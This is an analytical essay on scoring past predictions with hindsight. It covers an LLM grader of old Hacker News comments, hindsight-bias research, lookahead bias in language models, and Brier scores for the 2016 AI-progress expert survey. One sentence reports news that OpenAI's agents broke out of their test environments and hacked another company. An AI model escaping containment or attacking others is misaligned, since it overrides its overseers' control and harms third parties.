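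The prompt first asks the model to use "our benefit of hindsight". It then asks for a summary of the article and discussion, an account of what happened later, awards for the "most prescient" and "most wrong" comments, any other notable points, letter grades for specific people, and a score from 0 to 10 for how interesting the thread is in retrospect. It doesn't define a prediction or tell the model to skip comments that make none, and it lets the model choose whom to grade. The prompt also includes a sample list of grades in which a user called "fsflover" gets an F. One reader worried that the example could lead the model to mark down supporters of free software, since FSF usually stands for the Free Software Foundation.

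Karpathy's *Hall of Fame* (2025) ranks 1,505 commenters by their grades. The published scores fit this formula:

S = (n × g + 3 × 3.07) / (n + 3)

Here n is the number of grades a person received and g is their average, with 4.3 for an A+, 4 for an A, 3 for a B and 0 for an F. The formula in effect gives everyone three extra grades of about a B. The person in last place received three Fs and a D, which average 0.25, but the extra grades raise their published score to 1.46. The adjustment is sensible because it stops someone with a few lucky comments from taking first place. Formulas of this kind normally use the average of all the grades as the value of the extra grades, so a typical graded comment probably earned a B.

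### What the model counted as a prediction

Some of the grades went to real forecasts. One commenter predicted that within five to ten years JavaScript skills would no longer matter and that C++ would provide more jobs building web pages. The model gave this an F, and a grader with a strict resolution rule would also mark it wrong. Another commenter expected the virtual-reality company Oculus to be more successful in the long term than Pebble, which made smartwatches. Pebble shut down about a year later, so the forecast was right, but it was fairly safe because Facebook had already bought Oculus for about $2 billion.

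The model also graded comments that weren't forecasts. It gave an A to an accurate account of how the US Army Air Forces stripped guns from their bombers in the Second World War. It gave a B- to a comment about the logistics of invitations, although its own note on that comment begins "no predictions". In the Hacker News discussion of the project (2025), Karpathy agreed that the model was too willing to grade comments that were good or bad in a general sense. He also noticed that it recognised many usernames and seemed slightly biased by who the commenters were.

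Readers found more serious errors when they compared the grades with the original comments. One person had written that they would "love to see" Apple's programming language Swift on more platforms, and that it could become a serious competitor to JavaScript. The model quoted only the second part and gave it a C-, treating a hope as a failed forecast. Another had written that they disliked the atmosphere of the website Product Hunt. The model marked them down for underestimating how long that atmosphere could last, which the comment hadn't mentioned.

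### Four comments about AI

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015. Karpathy's *HN Time Capsule* (2025) lists 376 comments on the announcement, and the language model grader gave the thread 10 out of 10 for interest. Commenters discussed the same news in a second thread that day.

An OpenAI model graded comments about OpenAI for one of the company's founding members, which is an obvious conflict of interest. But its analysis wasn't flattering. It wrote that the original promise of an open non-profit "now reads almost like an alternate timeline". A grader can also get the outcome wrong despite having hindsight. The model called OpenAI a "capped-profit" company, meaning one that limits its investors' returns, but that was out of date because OpenAI had announced a new structure about six weeks earlier.

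One comment from that day got a D. By the model's summary, the commenter had dismissed the whole thing as a PR stunt by people who "don't understand AI". The model's reason for the grade was that OpenAI's technical impact had been enormous. However, the comment was about the founders' motives and knowledge in 2015. Later success is some evidence that they understood AI, but there was better evidence at the time. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) named Ilya Sutskever, a leading deep-learning researcher, among the new organisation's staff. He had also led the 2011 work on generating text with recurrent networks. A reader could have called the second half of the comment wrong the next morning, at least about the researchers. (The commenter may have meant the funders, who included Elon Musk and Peter Thiel.)

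A comment from 25 December also got a D. It called modern AI a "glorified calculator" and said that serious work on anything like human-level AI had basically stopped. The model wrote that this had "aged very badly", but neither claim was about the future. Whether AI in 2015 was a glorified calculator depends on what counts as intelligence, and we can't settle that from the abilities of a model built in 2025. The claim about research was already false when the commenter made it, because DeepMind had been working towards general AI since 2010.

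The model gave an A to a comment from 28 December because it "correctly anticipates" using machine learning to search for good designs and settings for other such systems. This became an active field, and a well-known paper on using one neural network to design others appeared in 2016. But researchers were already using machine learning to choose settings by 2012. If the comment was only about settings, it described existing practice and, by the standard Luu applied to Kurzweil, shouldn't count as a prediction. If it was about designs, it was a good early suggestion, though the commenter may have been proposing a method without forecasting that people would adopt it.

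In the fourth comment, from 31 December, the commenter said that a certain kind of automatically built system was not yet as powerful as humans. The model wrote that this was correct in 2015 and that later methods had closed the gap, and it gave the comment a B. If the later progress lowered the grade, the model marked the commenter down for a claim that was accurate at the time.

The two Ds may be fair grades for comments that were wrong about 2015, but none of the four grades is good evidence of whether the commenters had foresight.

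### Fischhoff's experiments

People make the same kind of mistake, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured in three experiments reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). In the first, people read short accounts of events they were unlikely to know about, such as a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. The four possible outcomes of that conflict were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Fischhoff told each of four groups that a different outcome had happened, and did not tell a fifth group the outcome. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been. *Hindsight bias*, an entry on the website GreaterWrong, describes this design but credits the experiment to a different paper.

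People who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%, compared with about 57% among those told that the British had won. The effect also appeared in groups told a false outcome, so memory of the real history doesn't fully explain it. Learning the outcome also changed which facts in the account people thought were relevant. A grader of old comments can make the same mistake by treating the sentence that matches later events as the comment's main point.

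In the second experiment, Fischhoff told people the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. In the third, he asked people who knew the outcome to estimate how others had answered without knowing it. Both groups still gave the reported outcome too high a probability. Fischhoff called this "creeping determinism". AHRQ PSNet's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2005), a summary for US health workers, defines the term as the tendency to see reported outcomes as having been relatively inevitable. The second experiment matters most for grading because it suggests that telling graders to ignore the outcome won't be enough, and Karpathy's prompt told the model to use the outcome.

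Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also studied how people remember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students in Israel to give probabilities for possible events, such as a surprise meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao (MediaCat, *I knew it all along*). After the visits, the same students tried to recall their numbers. About three-quarters remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. One advantage of forum comments is that they are dated, so graders don't have to rely on forecasters' memories.

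Later replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments. One, with 890 participants, repeated the second experiment and found the bias. The other two failed, and one of them, published in 2025, concluded that the original experiment had low replicability. But a 2004 meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies and found the bias, with an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If the estimates follow a bell curve, a typical person who knows the outcome will rate it as more foreseeable than about 65% of people who don't.

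That effect is moderate, too small to turn every A into an F. It matters most for doubtful cases, such as comments a grader could read in two ways. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes how people who find the past unsurprising also underestimate how much they have to learn, so the future keeps surprising them.

### Do language models have the same bias?

A language model trained on text about an event can use that knowledge even when the prompt doesn't include it. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests for this with Llama-3.3-70B, whose training text ends in December 2023. In one example, the researchers asked the model whether Amazon's capital spending went up or down in the third quarter of 2020. The prompt included a date but no financial information, and it allowed the answer "unknown". The model gave "up" a probability of about 97%. The spending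 had in fact risen from 5.5% to 9.0% of Amazon's assets.

The paper turns this into a measure:

L = P(up) + P(down)

The rest of the probability goes to "unknown". An L near 0 shows no sign that the model recalls the outcome, while an L near 1 means it is answering as if it already has the information. One example can't prove recall, because a high value could also come from a confident guess; anyone might expect a fast-growing company to spend more. Comparing L across many dates before and after the model's training text ends gives better evidence.

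Hindsight bias requires a judge to exaggerate how foreseeable an outcome was, not just to recall it. A well-designed grader could know what happened and still report that most informed people in 2015 had expected something else. Research on whether language models can do this is very new. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) examines a related question, whether luck in one result affects a model's next decision through the lessons it writes afterwards. It cites another 2026 study of how seeing future data affects models' judgements about patients. Neither study is about grading old forecasts, so it is still unclear how large the bias is in that task.

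A direct test could copy Fischhoff's first experiment. A researcher would write an account of an invented conflict, which the model couldn't have read about, and give each version a different ending. If the model rates each ending as more likely when told that it happened, the model has hindsight bias. The researcher could then test whether telling the model to ignore the ending reduces the bias.

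Asking for more than one estimate is a common remedy for human bias. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) suggests, judging by its title, that this doesn't always work for models. Another possible check is to look for hindsight bias in the grader's explanations. *BAIT* (2026), a test of whether language models can spot wording in news that biases readers, lists phrases such as "it was always clear that" as signs of hindsight bias. Under its criteria, a writer can say that the critics were right if the writer also reports how divided opinion was at the time. The model's notes on the four AI comments include nothing about how likely anything looked in 2015.

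### A procedure that limits the bias

A procedure can limit how many of a grader's decisions are influenced by the outcome, but it can't erase the grader's knowledge of the last ten years. This version combines the lessons of Fischhoff's experiments with several suggestions from the Hacker News discussion.

1. Extract the claims before looking up any outcomes. Someone lists every claim about the future in neutral words and removes the usernames. If a comment has no such claim, it gets no grade.
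2. Write a resolution rule for each claim, with a deadline, from texts of the time, such as the announcement that people were discussing.
3. Grade all the claims, or a random sample of them.
4. Mix in the opposite of each claim without telling the graders which version is real.
5. Give the claims to several graders who can't see each other's answers.
6. Use as a baseline the probabilities that an ordinary informed person would have given at the time.

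Removing usernames won't fully hide who wrote a comment, because language models can sometimes identify a well-known writer from style alone. Rewriting the claims in neutral words also helps hide the author, but the rewriter could easily make a vague remark sound like a forecast, as the model did with the comment about Swift, so the original text should stay on record.

Random sampling matters because people remember their successes. In the 2025 discussion, one user asked where to collect a prize for having written in 2015, "I don't think there will be any more AI winters", meaning collapses in funding and interest. Another user replied that this isn't testable because it has no end date. A grader could make it testable by asking whether a collapse would occur by the end of 2025, and the user was right on that version. But the user brought up the comment because it had turned out well, and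 nobody brought up the opposite predictions.

A larger exercise had a similar problem. *How prescient was the early AI safety community?* (Luke, 2026) reports asking Claude models to judge significant documents about AI risk from before 2015. The exercise was prompted by news that OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked another company, which resembled what that community had predicted. One conclusion was that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky was both the most wrong and the most prescient, but this may only mean that he made the most predictions. Someone who makes 200 claims has many more chances to top both lists than someone who makes ten. Only a hit rate over all the claims can correct for this.

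The opposite claims provide a check on the graders. If 100 claims each have an exact opposite, then 100 of the 200 statements must be true. A grader who marks 120 as true has been too generous at least 20 times. In Karpathy's project, the typical grade seems to have been a B. Without such a check, it's hard to tell whether the commenters predicted well or the model graded too generously.

Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. Running the same model five times will average out some random variation, but all five runs share the same training text and knowledge of the outcome. A mixture of people and models from different companies would be better, though they would all know the outcome too. Kurzweil's human graders disagreed widely, so the results should include the spread of the grades as well as the average.

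### "A PR stunt", graded again

This procedure changes the grade of the comment about the PR stunt. The first step is to list the comment's claims about the future, and the model's summary contains none. The commenter said that the announcement was a stunt and that the people behind it didn't understand AI, which are both claims about 2015.

A more generous grader might look for an implied forecast, since calling something a stunt suggests that little will come of it. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces the founding announcement, which suggests two versions of this forecast. The announcement says OpenAI's goal is to "advance digital intelligence", so the forecast could be that OpenAI would produce no important research. It also describes a non-profit organisation "free from financial obligations", so the forecast could instead be that OpenAI wouldn't keep to its ideals.

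| Reading of the comment | Question for the grader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's project | How does it look with hindsight? | D |
| A claim about 2015 | Did the people behind OpenAI understand AI? | Wrong about the researchers |
| A forecast about research | By the end of 2025, will other researchers widely build on OpenAI's work? | Wrong: they did |
| A forecast about ideals | At the end of 2025, will OpenAI still be free of any need to make money? | Right: it wasn't |

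Ebrahim's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* gives good support for the last result. It describes OpenAI's change from a non-profit into a business increasingly focused on profits, and reports that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. Judged on that change, the commenter might deserve a B or better. The broken promise appears in the model's analysis of the announcement, but the model graded this comment on technical impact. A grader who had to write the grading rule from the 2015 announcement would at least have noticed two possible rules.

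A baseline also makes the forecast about research look less foolish. Suppose the commenter was 90% sure that OpenAI wouldn't become important, while a typical informed reader in 2015 was 80% sure, because most new laboratories don't. Since OpenAI did become important, the commenter's Brier score is 0.9² = 0.81 and the reader's is 0.8² = 0.64. The commenter's skill is

1 − 0.81 / 0.64 = −0.27

so the commenter did worse than the baseline, but the baseline did badly too. A grader who looks only at the outcome would blame the commenter for an error that most informed people would have shared. These probabilities are invented, because nobody asked readers for theirs.

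The fairest label for this comment is "not a forecast". Removing its D would raise the commenter's published score from 2.23 to 2.35, a gain of about eight places among 1,505 people. That change is small, but applying the same correction to other comments would remove many grades, including some of the As at the top of the ranking, and leave many commenters with too few forecasts to rank.

### Models that have read only old text

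The hardest part of the procedure is finding a baseline, since nobody can now poll the readers of 2015 about what they expected. One possible substitute is a language model trained only on text from before a chosen date. A grader could prompt the model to estimate how likely a claim is and use that estimate as the baseline, because the training text would not include the outcome. For the same reason, the model could also extract the claims without being influenced by which ones came true.

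Talkie, released in April 2026, is one such model. Its training text comes from before 1931, so it could give a baseline for forecasts about the 1930s and 1940s. It is little use for any of the forecasts about language discussed here. Even Turing's 1950 forecast was about digital computers, which didn't exist in 1930, and a question about a 2015 start-up would need pages of explanation.

Finance researchers have built models with more suitable training cutoffs. They want to test whether a model could have predicted share prices from the news, but a model trained on text about a crash will seem better at predicting it than it really is. To avoid this, they train a series of models with a new cutoff each year. ChronoGPT, for example, has versions with cutoffs from 1999 onwards, including one for the period of Karpathy's project.

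These models are much smaller than GPT-5.1 and were trained on much less text. A weak model may misinterpret the question or give nearly every event the same probability. Its answers would then be free of hindsight but a poor guide to what an informed person expected. Before using one as a baseline, a grader should test it on a few hundred ordinary questions from the year after its cutoff and measure its calibration. If it can't beat a constant forecast of 50%, its forecasts about OpenAI's prospects are of little use.

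Later text can also leak in. A scanned book from 1925 may have a modern introduction, and a web page dated 2014 may include a paragraph added in 2019. Developers often use recent examples, written by people or newer models, to teach a model to answer questions, and these can also carry modern knowledge. The Amazon test is a way to check for leaks, because a model with a true 2015 cutoff should mostly answer "unknown" when asked what happened in 2020.

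Some forecasters instead give a modern model a search engine that returns only old pages. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, estimated that about 1.65% of all its search results still revealed something from after the date of the question. It found no material effect on the system's measured accuracy, even after dropping forecasts that might have benefited. But small leaks add up. If a model reads 20 results for each question, and each has an independent 1.65% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one is

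1 − 0.9835²⁰ = 0.28

or 28%. The search filter also does nothing about what the model learned in training, which for a grader of famous events is the larger problem.

Choosing a training cutoff for grading comments from December 2015 is awkward, even if no later text leaks in. Text that ends in 2014 doesn't mention OpenAI, so the grader would have to describe the new laboratory, its staff and its funding, and could influence the answer through the choice of details. Extending the text to 31 December 2015 would add those facts, but it might also add the forum's reactions, including the comment the model is supposed to help grade.

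## The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2016 survey in which 352 machine-learning researchers estimated when machines would be able to do tasks such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel. Unlike the Hacker News readers in 2015, these researchers were asked for probabilities. Their forecasts cover 32 tasks and also come with definitions and dates, so a grader can calculate a proper Brier score. The forecasts scored fairly well in 2023, but those about text scored badly by 2026 because the researchers had underestimated progress.

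### Who answered, and what "feasible" meant

Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. About 21% took part, in May and June 2016, and most of them worked at universities. The invitation didn't mention the subject, so that people with strong views about the future of AI would not be more likely to reply. Each researcher saw a few of the tasks, chosen at random, and each task received 24 to 52 answers.

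The researchers estimated when each task would be "feasible". AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) defines a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". The researchers were asked to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to do so.

This definition keeps business decisions out of the forecast. A machine that could run a bank's telephone service counts even if no bank wants one. But a grader sometimes has to guess what a laboratory could have done. For example, the researchers gave a 90% chance that within ten years a program would beat the best human players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds. If no rich laboratory has tried to build such a program, its absence is weak evidence that the task isn't feasible.

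The definition also affects the deadline, because a laboratory might need until nearly June 2027 to demonstrate a task that was feasible in June 2026. A success in late 2026 can therefore still prove a ten-year forecast right, and any verdict of "false" before mid-2027 is provisional.

### Two questions with the same meaning

Half of the researchers answered a date question, estimating how many years it would take for the task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half answered a probability question, estimating the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both sets of answers are points on the same curve of probability over time, so they should match, but they often didn't, as these medians from AI Impacts show.

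| Task | Date question: years until a 50% chance | Probability question: chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 7 | 25% |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 10 | 27.5% |
| Film a scene from a new angle, given a short video of it | 10 | 50% |
| Produce a song that passes for a particular singer's | 10 | 60% |

The largest conflict in the table is over the essay task. One group gave machines an even chance of doing it within seven years, while the other gave them only a one-in-four chance within ten. Forecasts also conflicted for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers asked for a date put an even chance 40 years away, but those asked for the probability within 40 years gave only 30%.

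The probability question usually produces later forecasts. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, compared ten tasks and found later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two. Grace and colleagues knew of no clear evidence about which question gives more accurate answers, so they averaged the answers to both.

Asking about jobs instead of tasks made an even bigger difference. Respondents gave a median probability of 10% that machines would be able to do every task within 20 years, but 0.01% that they would be able to do every job, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

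A grader who reports "the experts' score" therefore has to say which question the experts answered.

### Levermore's score in 2023

In February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, Levermore of the research organisation Rethink Priorities scored the answers to the date question. He subtracted a year from that interval because of the definition of "feasible", so he compared the tasks that machines could do at the time with the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey.

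He judged that machines could do 10 of the 32 tasks. By his estimate the researchers had expected about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21, somewhat better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. He then tested whether a more cautious or a bolder group would have done better:

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every wait 1.5 times longer | 0.26 to 0.27 |
| Every wait 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 |
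| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| The same dates, shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 |

The last row suggests that the researchers had some idea of which tasks AI would achieve first. Levermore concluded that the results should slightly increase trust in the same experts' forecasts for later dates.

His rounding makes these figures less precise than they look. The researchers gave dates for only three probabilities, so Levermore used the highest one whose date had passed after 5.5 years. For translation, they gave a 10% chance after 3 years and a 50% chance after 7. He scored this as 10%, although a straight line between the two points gives 35%. If the 10% date had not yet passed, he also used 10%. The rounded probabilities add up to 6.8 expected successes, compared with the 9 he had estimated by eye.

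With the same rounding, the shifted dates score 0.24 if every wait is multiplied by 1.5 and 0.25 if every wait is divided by 1.5. The original forecasts still score best, but changing one or two verdicts could remove their lead.

### One essay, one verdict

Levermore called his verdicts somewhat subjective and thought the true number of successes could be anywhere from 7 to 15. After rounding, 24 of the 32 tasks had a probability of 10%. Changing the verdict on any of these from false to true raises the squared gap from 0.01 to 0.81, and so raises the overall score by

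(0.81 − 0.01) / 32 = 0.025

He first published a score of 0.19. Two days later he changed his verdicts on two tasks, winning at the strategy game StarCraft and explaining a program's moves in a game, and the score became 0.21. The whole change came from the verdict on explaining moves, because the StarCraft forecast was 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

The history essay was the most disputed task. On the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released three months earlier, was already writing students' essays. A philosophy professor had called one of them the best paper in the class before the student confessed. Levermore replied that the student might not have let ChatGPT write all of it. He also cited a teacher who had judged two of ChatGPT's history essays below average. Another reader had ChatGPT answer the survey's sample question,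 about whaling and the industrial revolution. A history teacher gave the answer 5, or perhaps 6, out of 9.

"False" was a reasonable verdict on that evidence, but two weeks after Levermore published his article, OpenAI released GPT-4 and reported that it got the top mark in the US history exam for advanced high-school students, which includes essays. Levermore later wrote that he thought GPT-4 met the standard and had probably been fully developed by February. The definition of "feasible" includes finished models that the public hasn't seen. Marking the essay forecast true changes the score to 0.24, almost the same as the score for always saying 50%.

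### Text was already different

Levermore noticed that text generation and coding had moved faster than the researchers expected, and games and robotics more slowly. His table lets readers measure the difference. In ten of the 32 tasks, the machine receives text and produces text. The other 22 involve images, sound, games, robots or other things.

| Tasks | Expected successes, after rounding | Successes by February 2023 | Brier score |
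|---|---|---|---|
| 10 text tasks | 1.4 | 4 | 0.27 |
| 22 other tasks | 5.4 | 6 | 0.18 |

For the other tasks, the total was about right partly because errors in both directions cancelled. The researchers gave at least even odds to beating the best StarCraft players, winning at Angry Birds, learning old Atari games in 20 minutes and folding laundry, but Levermore marked all four false. For the same period, he marked true three text tasks that had a rounded probability of only 10%: writing simple Python programs, answering open-ended factual questions, and answering questions that have no settled answer.

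### The ten-year probabilities

The first deadline in the probability question passed in mid-2026. The calculation below seems to be the first published score for these forecasts. It covers the same ten text tasks, each of which takes text as input and produces text as output. Choosing tasks by this rule prevents a grader from picking the ones with the most striking results. The rule excludes telephone banking, because callers speak, and explaining moves in a game, because the program has to play the game.

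Four of the ten tasks had a median probability of 50%: translating as well as a fluent but untrained bilingual person, writing simple Python code, answering factual questions with a short answer, and answering open-ended factual questions. All four appear to have been achieved by 2026, though a strict reader could object to some of them. In the Python task, for example, the system is supposed to receive only a description of a sorted list and some examples, while language models have seen many sorting programs in training. These objections don't affect the score, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the task was achieved.

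The other six verdicts do matter:

- **Questions with no settled answer (40%).** One of the survey's examples is "Is the thylacine extinct?" Levermore had already counted this as true in 2023, and models have improved a great deal since.
- **History essay (25%).** True since GPT-4 in March 2023. The essay also has to pass plagiarism detectors, which in 2016 meant programs that look for copied passages. Tools that try to recognise AI writing came later, and a grader should not add them to the test.
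- **Putnam competition (5%).** The task is to match the best entrants in a very hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best human scored 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, so some leakage is possible, but the proofs that models have produced since then make the verdict safe.
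- **Publishable theorems (5%).** The machine must routinely prove theorems good enough for a top journal, without help, and must also think of the theorems. By late 2026 AI had solved several famous open problems, well within the year that the definition allows. People had posed those problems, however, so a strict grader could say that the second half of the task is unproven. True is the more reasonable verdict, because a laboratory with such a model could also have it propose theorems.
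- **A newly discovered language (20%).** The machine must translate a difficult language as well as a team of experts, using one document that exists in both languages. In 2024 Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 model learned to translate into Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers, about as well as a person who studied the same materials. But those materials included a grammar book, and one learner is not a team of experts. The calculation counts this task as false for now.
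- **Best-selling novel (1%).** There is no well-known case of a machine writing a novel that reached the New York Times list, so this also counts as false. The task only requires a novel "good enough" to get there, and sales depend on publicity and the author's name as well as on quality. A grader who could test the quality alone might decide differently.

| Task | Chance by 2026 | Verdict | Squared gap |
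|---|---|---|---|
| Translate like an untrained bilingual | 50% | True | 0.25 |
| Simple Python code | 50% | True | 0.25 |
| Short factual questions | 50% | True | 0.25 |
| Open-ended factual questions | 50% | True | 0.25 |
| Questions with no settled answer | 40% | True | 0.36 |
| History essay | 25% | True | 0.5625 |
| Putnam competition | 5% | True | 0.9025 |
| Publishable theorems | 5% | True | 0.9025 |
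| Newly discovered language | 20% | False for now | 0.04 |
| Best-selling novel | 1% | False for now | 0.0001 |

The squared gaps add up to 3.7676, so the Brier score is 0.38, much worse than the 0.25 from assigning 50% to every forecast. The probabilities implied about three successes, and there were eight.

The forecasts score poorly however the two most doubtful tasks are judged. The score is 0.29 if the theorems task is judged false, and 0.44 if the theorems and newly discovered language tasks are both judged true. A best-selling novel by a machine would add 0.10 to either score.

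The two mathematics tasks account for almost half of the total. The score for the other eight tasks is 0.245, barely better than always forecasting 50%. The researchers' largest mistake was therefore about mathematics. Few people in 2016 would have expected a program trained mainly on text to be good at it.

The researchers also expected working with text to be harder for machines than most of the games and physical tasks on the list. Their median ten-year probabilities average 30% for the ten text tasks and 45% for the other 22. Those 22 are hard to score for 2026, since many depend on what a laboratory could have done with a game or a robot if it had tried.

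The date question gives a better result for the same ten tasks. With Levermore's rounding, its medians imply a 50% chance instead of 25% for the essay within ten years, and a 90% chance instead of 50% for short factual questions. The score is 0.29 with the verdicts in the table, and between 0.21 and 0.37 with different verdicts on the two doubtful tasks. Under the strictest verdicts, one half of the sample scores better than a coin flip and the other half scores worse, only because the two halves answered differently worded questions.

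Grace and colleagues' own averages, which combine both questions, look even better for the everyday tasks. They put a 50% chance of success at 9.6 years for the essay and 8 years for translation. Machines could write the essay after about 6.8 years, which gives a waiting-time ratio of 0.71, just inside the 30% margin. For the mathematics tasks, the averages were 33.8 years for the Putnam and 43.4 years for publishable theorems, with ratios of about 0.28 and 0.24.

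### Ten successes from one invention

The researchers expected three of the ten tasks to succeed, and eight did. This looks like very strong evidence of bad judgement, because if each task had an independent 30% chance, eight or more would succeed only about once in 600 tries.

The tasks were not independent, though. The transformer appeared a year after the survey, and language models based on it learned to write essays, write Python and answer factual questions. In the extreme case, one invention with a 30% chance of arriving in time would make all ten tasks feasible, and without it none would be. The chance of all ten succeeding would then be 30%, the same as for any one of them.

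Statisticians estimate how much evidence related outcomes provide with the formula

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of outcomes and ρ is the average correlation between them. Ten tasks with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones. The real correlation is unknown, but it was certainly well above zero.

In the extreme case, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives all ten tasks a 30% chance will get a Brier score of 0.49 if the invention arrives and 0.09 if it doesn't. The forecaster will get the worse score 30% of the time without having done anything wrong. A score of 0.38 on tasks like these is therefore consistent with good judgement and an unlikely event.

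The ten results probably reflect at least two advances. Machines could write a good essay in 2023 but could not match the best Putnam entrants until about 2025, after developers had added training in long chains of reasoning. The researchers underestimated both advances, which counts against them more than a single surprise would, but far less than eight separate surprises would.

The same problem affects the comparison with the other 22 tasks. Several of the games depended on similar methods, and progress on several tasks slowed together when laboratories lost interest in games.

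### What a median leaves out

Each median in the table combines the answers of a small number of people. The question about the best-selling novel received 27 answers, and the 1% is probably the median of about 13 of them. Each researcher answered questions about only a few tasks, so none of them made all ten forecasts, and the score of 0.38 combines the medians of ten different groups.

A median can also hide strong disagreement. Suppose five people give the essay task a 10% chance and five give it 90%, so the median is 50%. If the task is achieved, the median scores 0.25, while half the people score 0.81 and half score 0.01. The median scores better than the average of the individual scores, 0.41, but it doesn't show that five people were almost right.

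In the survey, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task within 30 years, while those who had taken theirs in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. A grader would need each person's answers to find out whether some researchers foresaw what happened with text. Even then, a few tasks per person would be too few to separate skill from luck.

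### Other people's scores

Two other sets of AI forecasts have similar Brier scores, and it is tempting to put them all in order.

| Forecasts | Questions | How far ahead | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey, date question (Levermore's verdicts) | 32 tasks | 5.5 years | 0.21 |
| 2016 survey, date question | 10 text tasks | 10 years | 0.29 |
| 2016 survey, probability question | 10 text tasks | 10 years | 0.38 |
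| Miles Brundage's forecasts for 2017 | 11 or 12 | Up to a year | 0.21 or 0.22 |
| Metaculus users | 64 yes-or-no AI questions | Varied | 0.207 |

Brundage, an AI policy researcher, published his forecasts in January 2017 and graded them a year later. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) gives his score as 0.22, but the printed sum includes a forecast he had decided to leave out. Without it, the score is 0.21.

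Brundage's results fit the pattern of trend forecasts doing better than capability forecasts. He made three forecasts by extending the curves for how well programs played Atari games, and all three came true. Their Brier score is 0.12, compared with 0.25 for his other eight forecasts. But two of the three depended on the same result, a program whose median score across the games was 434% of a professional tester's. That program used far more computing than earlier ones, and an expert Brundage consulted thought the forecasts would have failed if all the programs had used equal amounts.

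Brundage's mistakes were all overestimates of progress within a year, the opposite of the survey's mistakes about text. For example, he expected speech recognition to be essentially solved by the end of 2017. He suspected that he had listened too much to a few optimistic experts.

Metaculus, the forecasting site, analysed its users' record on AI. The combined forecast of all users scored 0.207, averaged over the time each question was open. A Metaculus formula that gives more weight to people with good records scored 0.182. Critics had called the users' performance on AI questions close to chance, citing a score of 0.237 from a smaller set of questions.

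These figures can't be ranked because the questions differed in difficulty. A forecaster who states an event's true chance, p, scores p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.05 for an event with a 95% chance. Even a perfect judge of probabilities would score worse than 0.207 on average on questions whose true chance is between 30% and 70%. Metaculus calculated that if its users had been perfectly calibrated on these 64 questions, they would still have scored worse than they did nearly a quarter of the time through bad luck.

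Easy questions can improve a forecaster's record. Brundage gave a 95% chance that nobody would build human-level AI in 2017, and called this a "freebie". Ten more forecasts as safe as that one would have improved his score from 0.21 to 0.11, even if he were no better at forecasting.

Metaculus users can also change their forecasts when news arrives, so part of the average comes from the last weeks before a question closes. The researchers surveyed in 2016 answered only once, ten years in advance. A fair comparison would need several groups to answer the same questions on the same day, and nobody arranged that for the survey's tasks.

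### How the dates moved

Later surveys show how researchers' expectations changed as language models improved. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 296 new researchers and matched the answers of 49 people from the 2016 survey, as they report in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (2022). The predicted date for AI writing a best-selling novel moved from 2059 to 2034. (Grace and colleagues combined the 2016 answers differently and got 2049.) Zhang and colleagues suggest that the first transformer-based language models may explain the change.

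Despite those models, the 50% date for machines that outperform workers at every task moved later, from 2062 to 2076, among the 49 people who answered twice. A change of that size could be chance in such a small group. The respondents seem not to have taken progress in language as evidence of progress on other tasks.

The next two surveys were much larger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes one of 738 researchers in the summer of 2022 and another of 2,778 in October 2023.

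| Survey | 50% date for machines that outperform people at every task |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |

The forecast date moved by one year in the first six years and by 13 years in the next 14 months, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2022 and 2023 surveys did not question the same people, but limiting the 2023 answers to authors from the two conferences used in 2022 made little difference. Such a large change is hard to explain unless the researchers were surprised.

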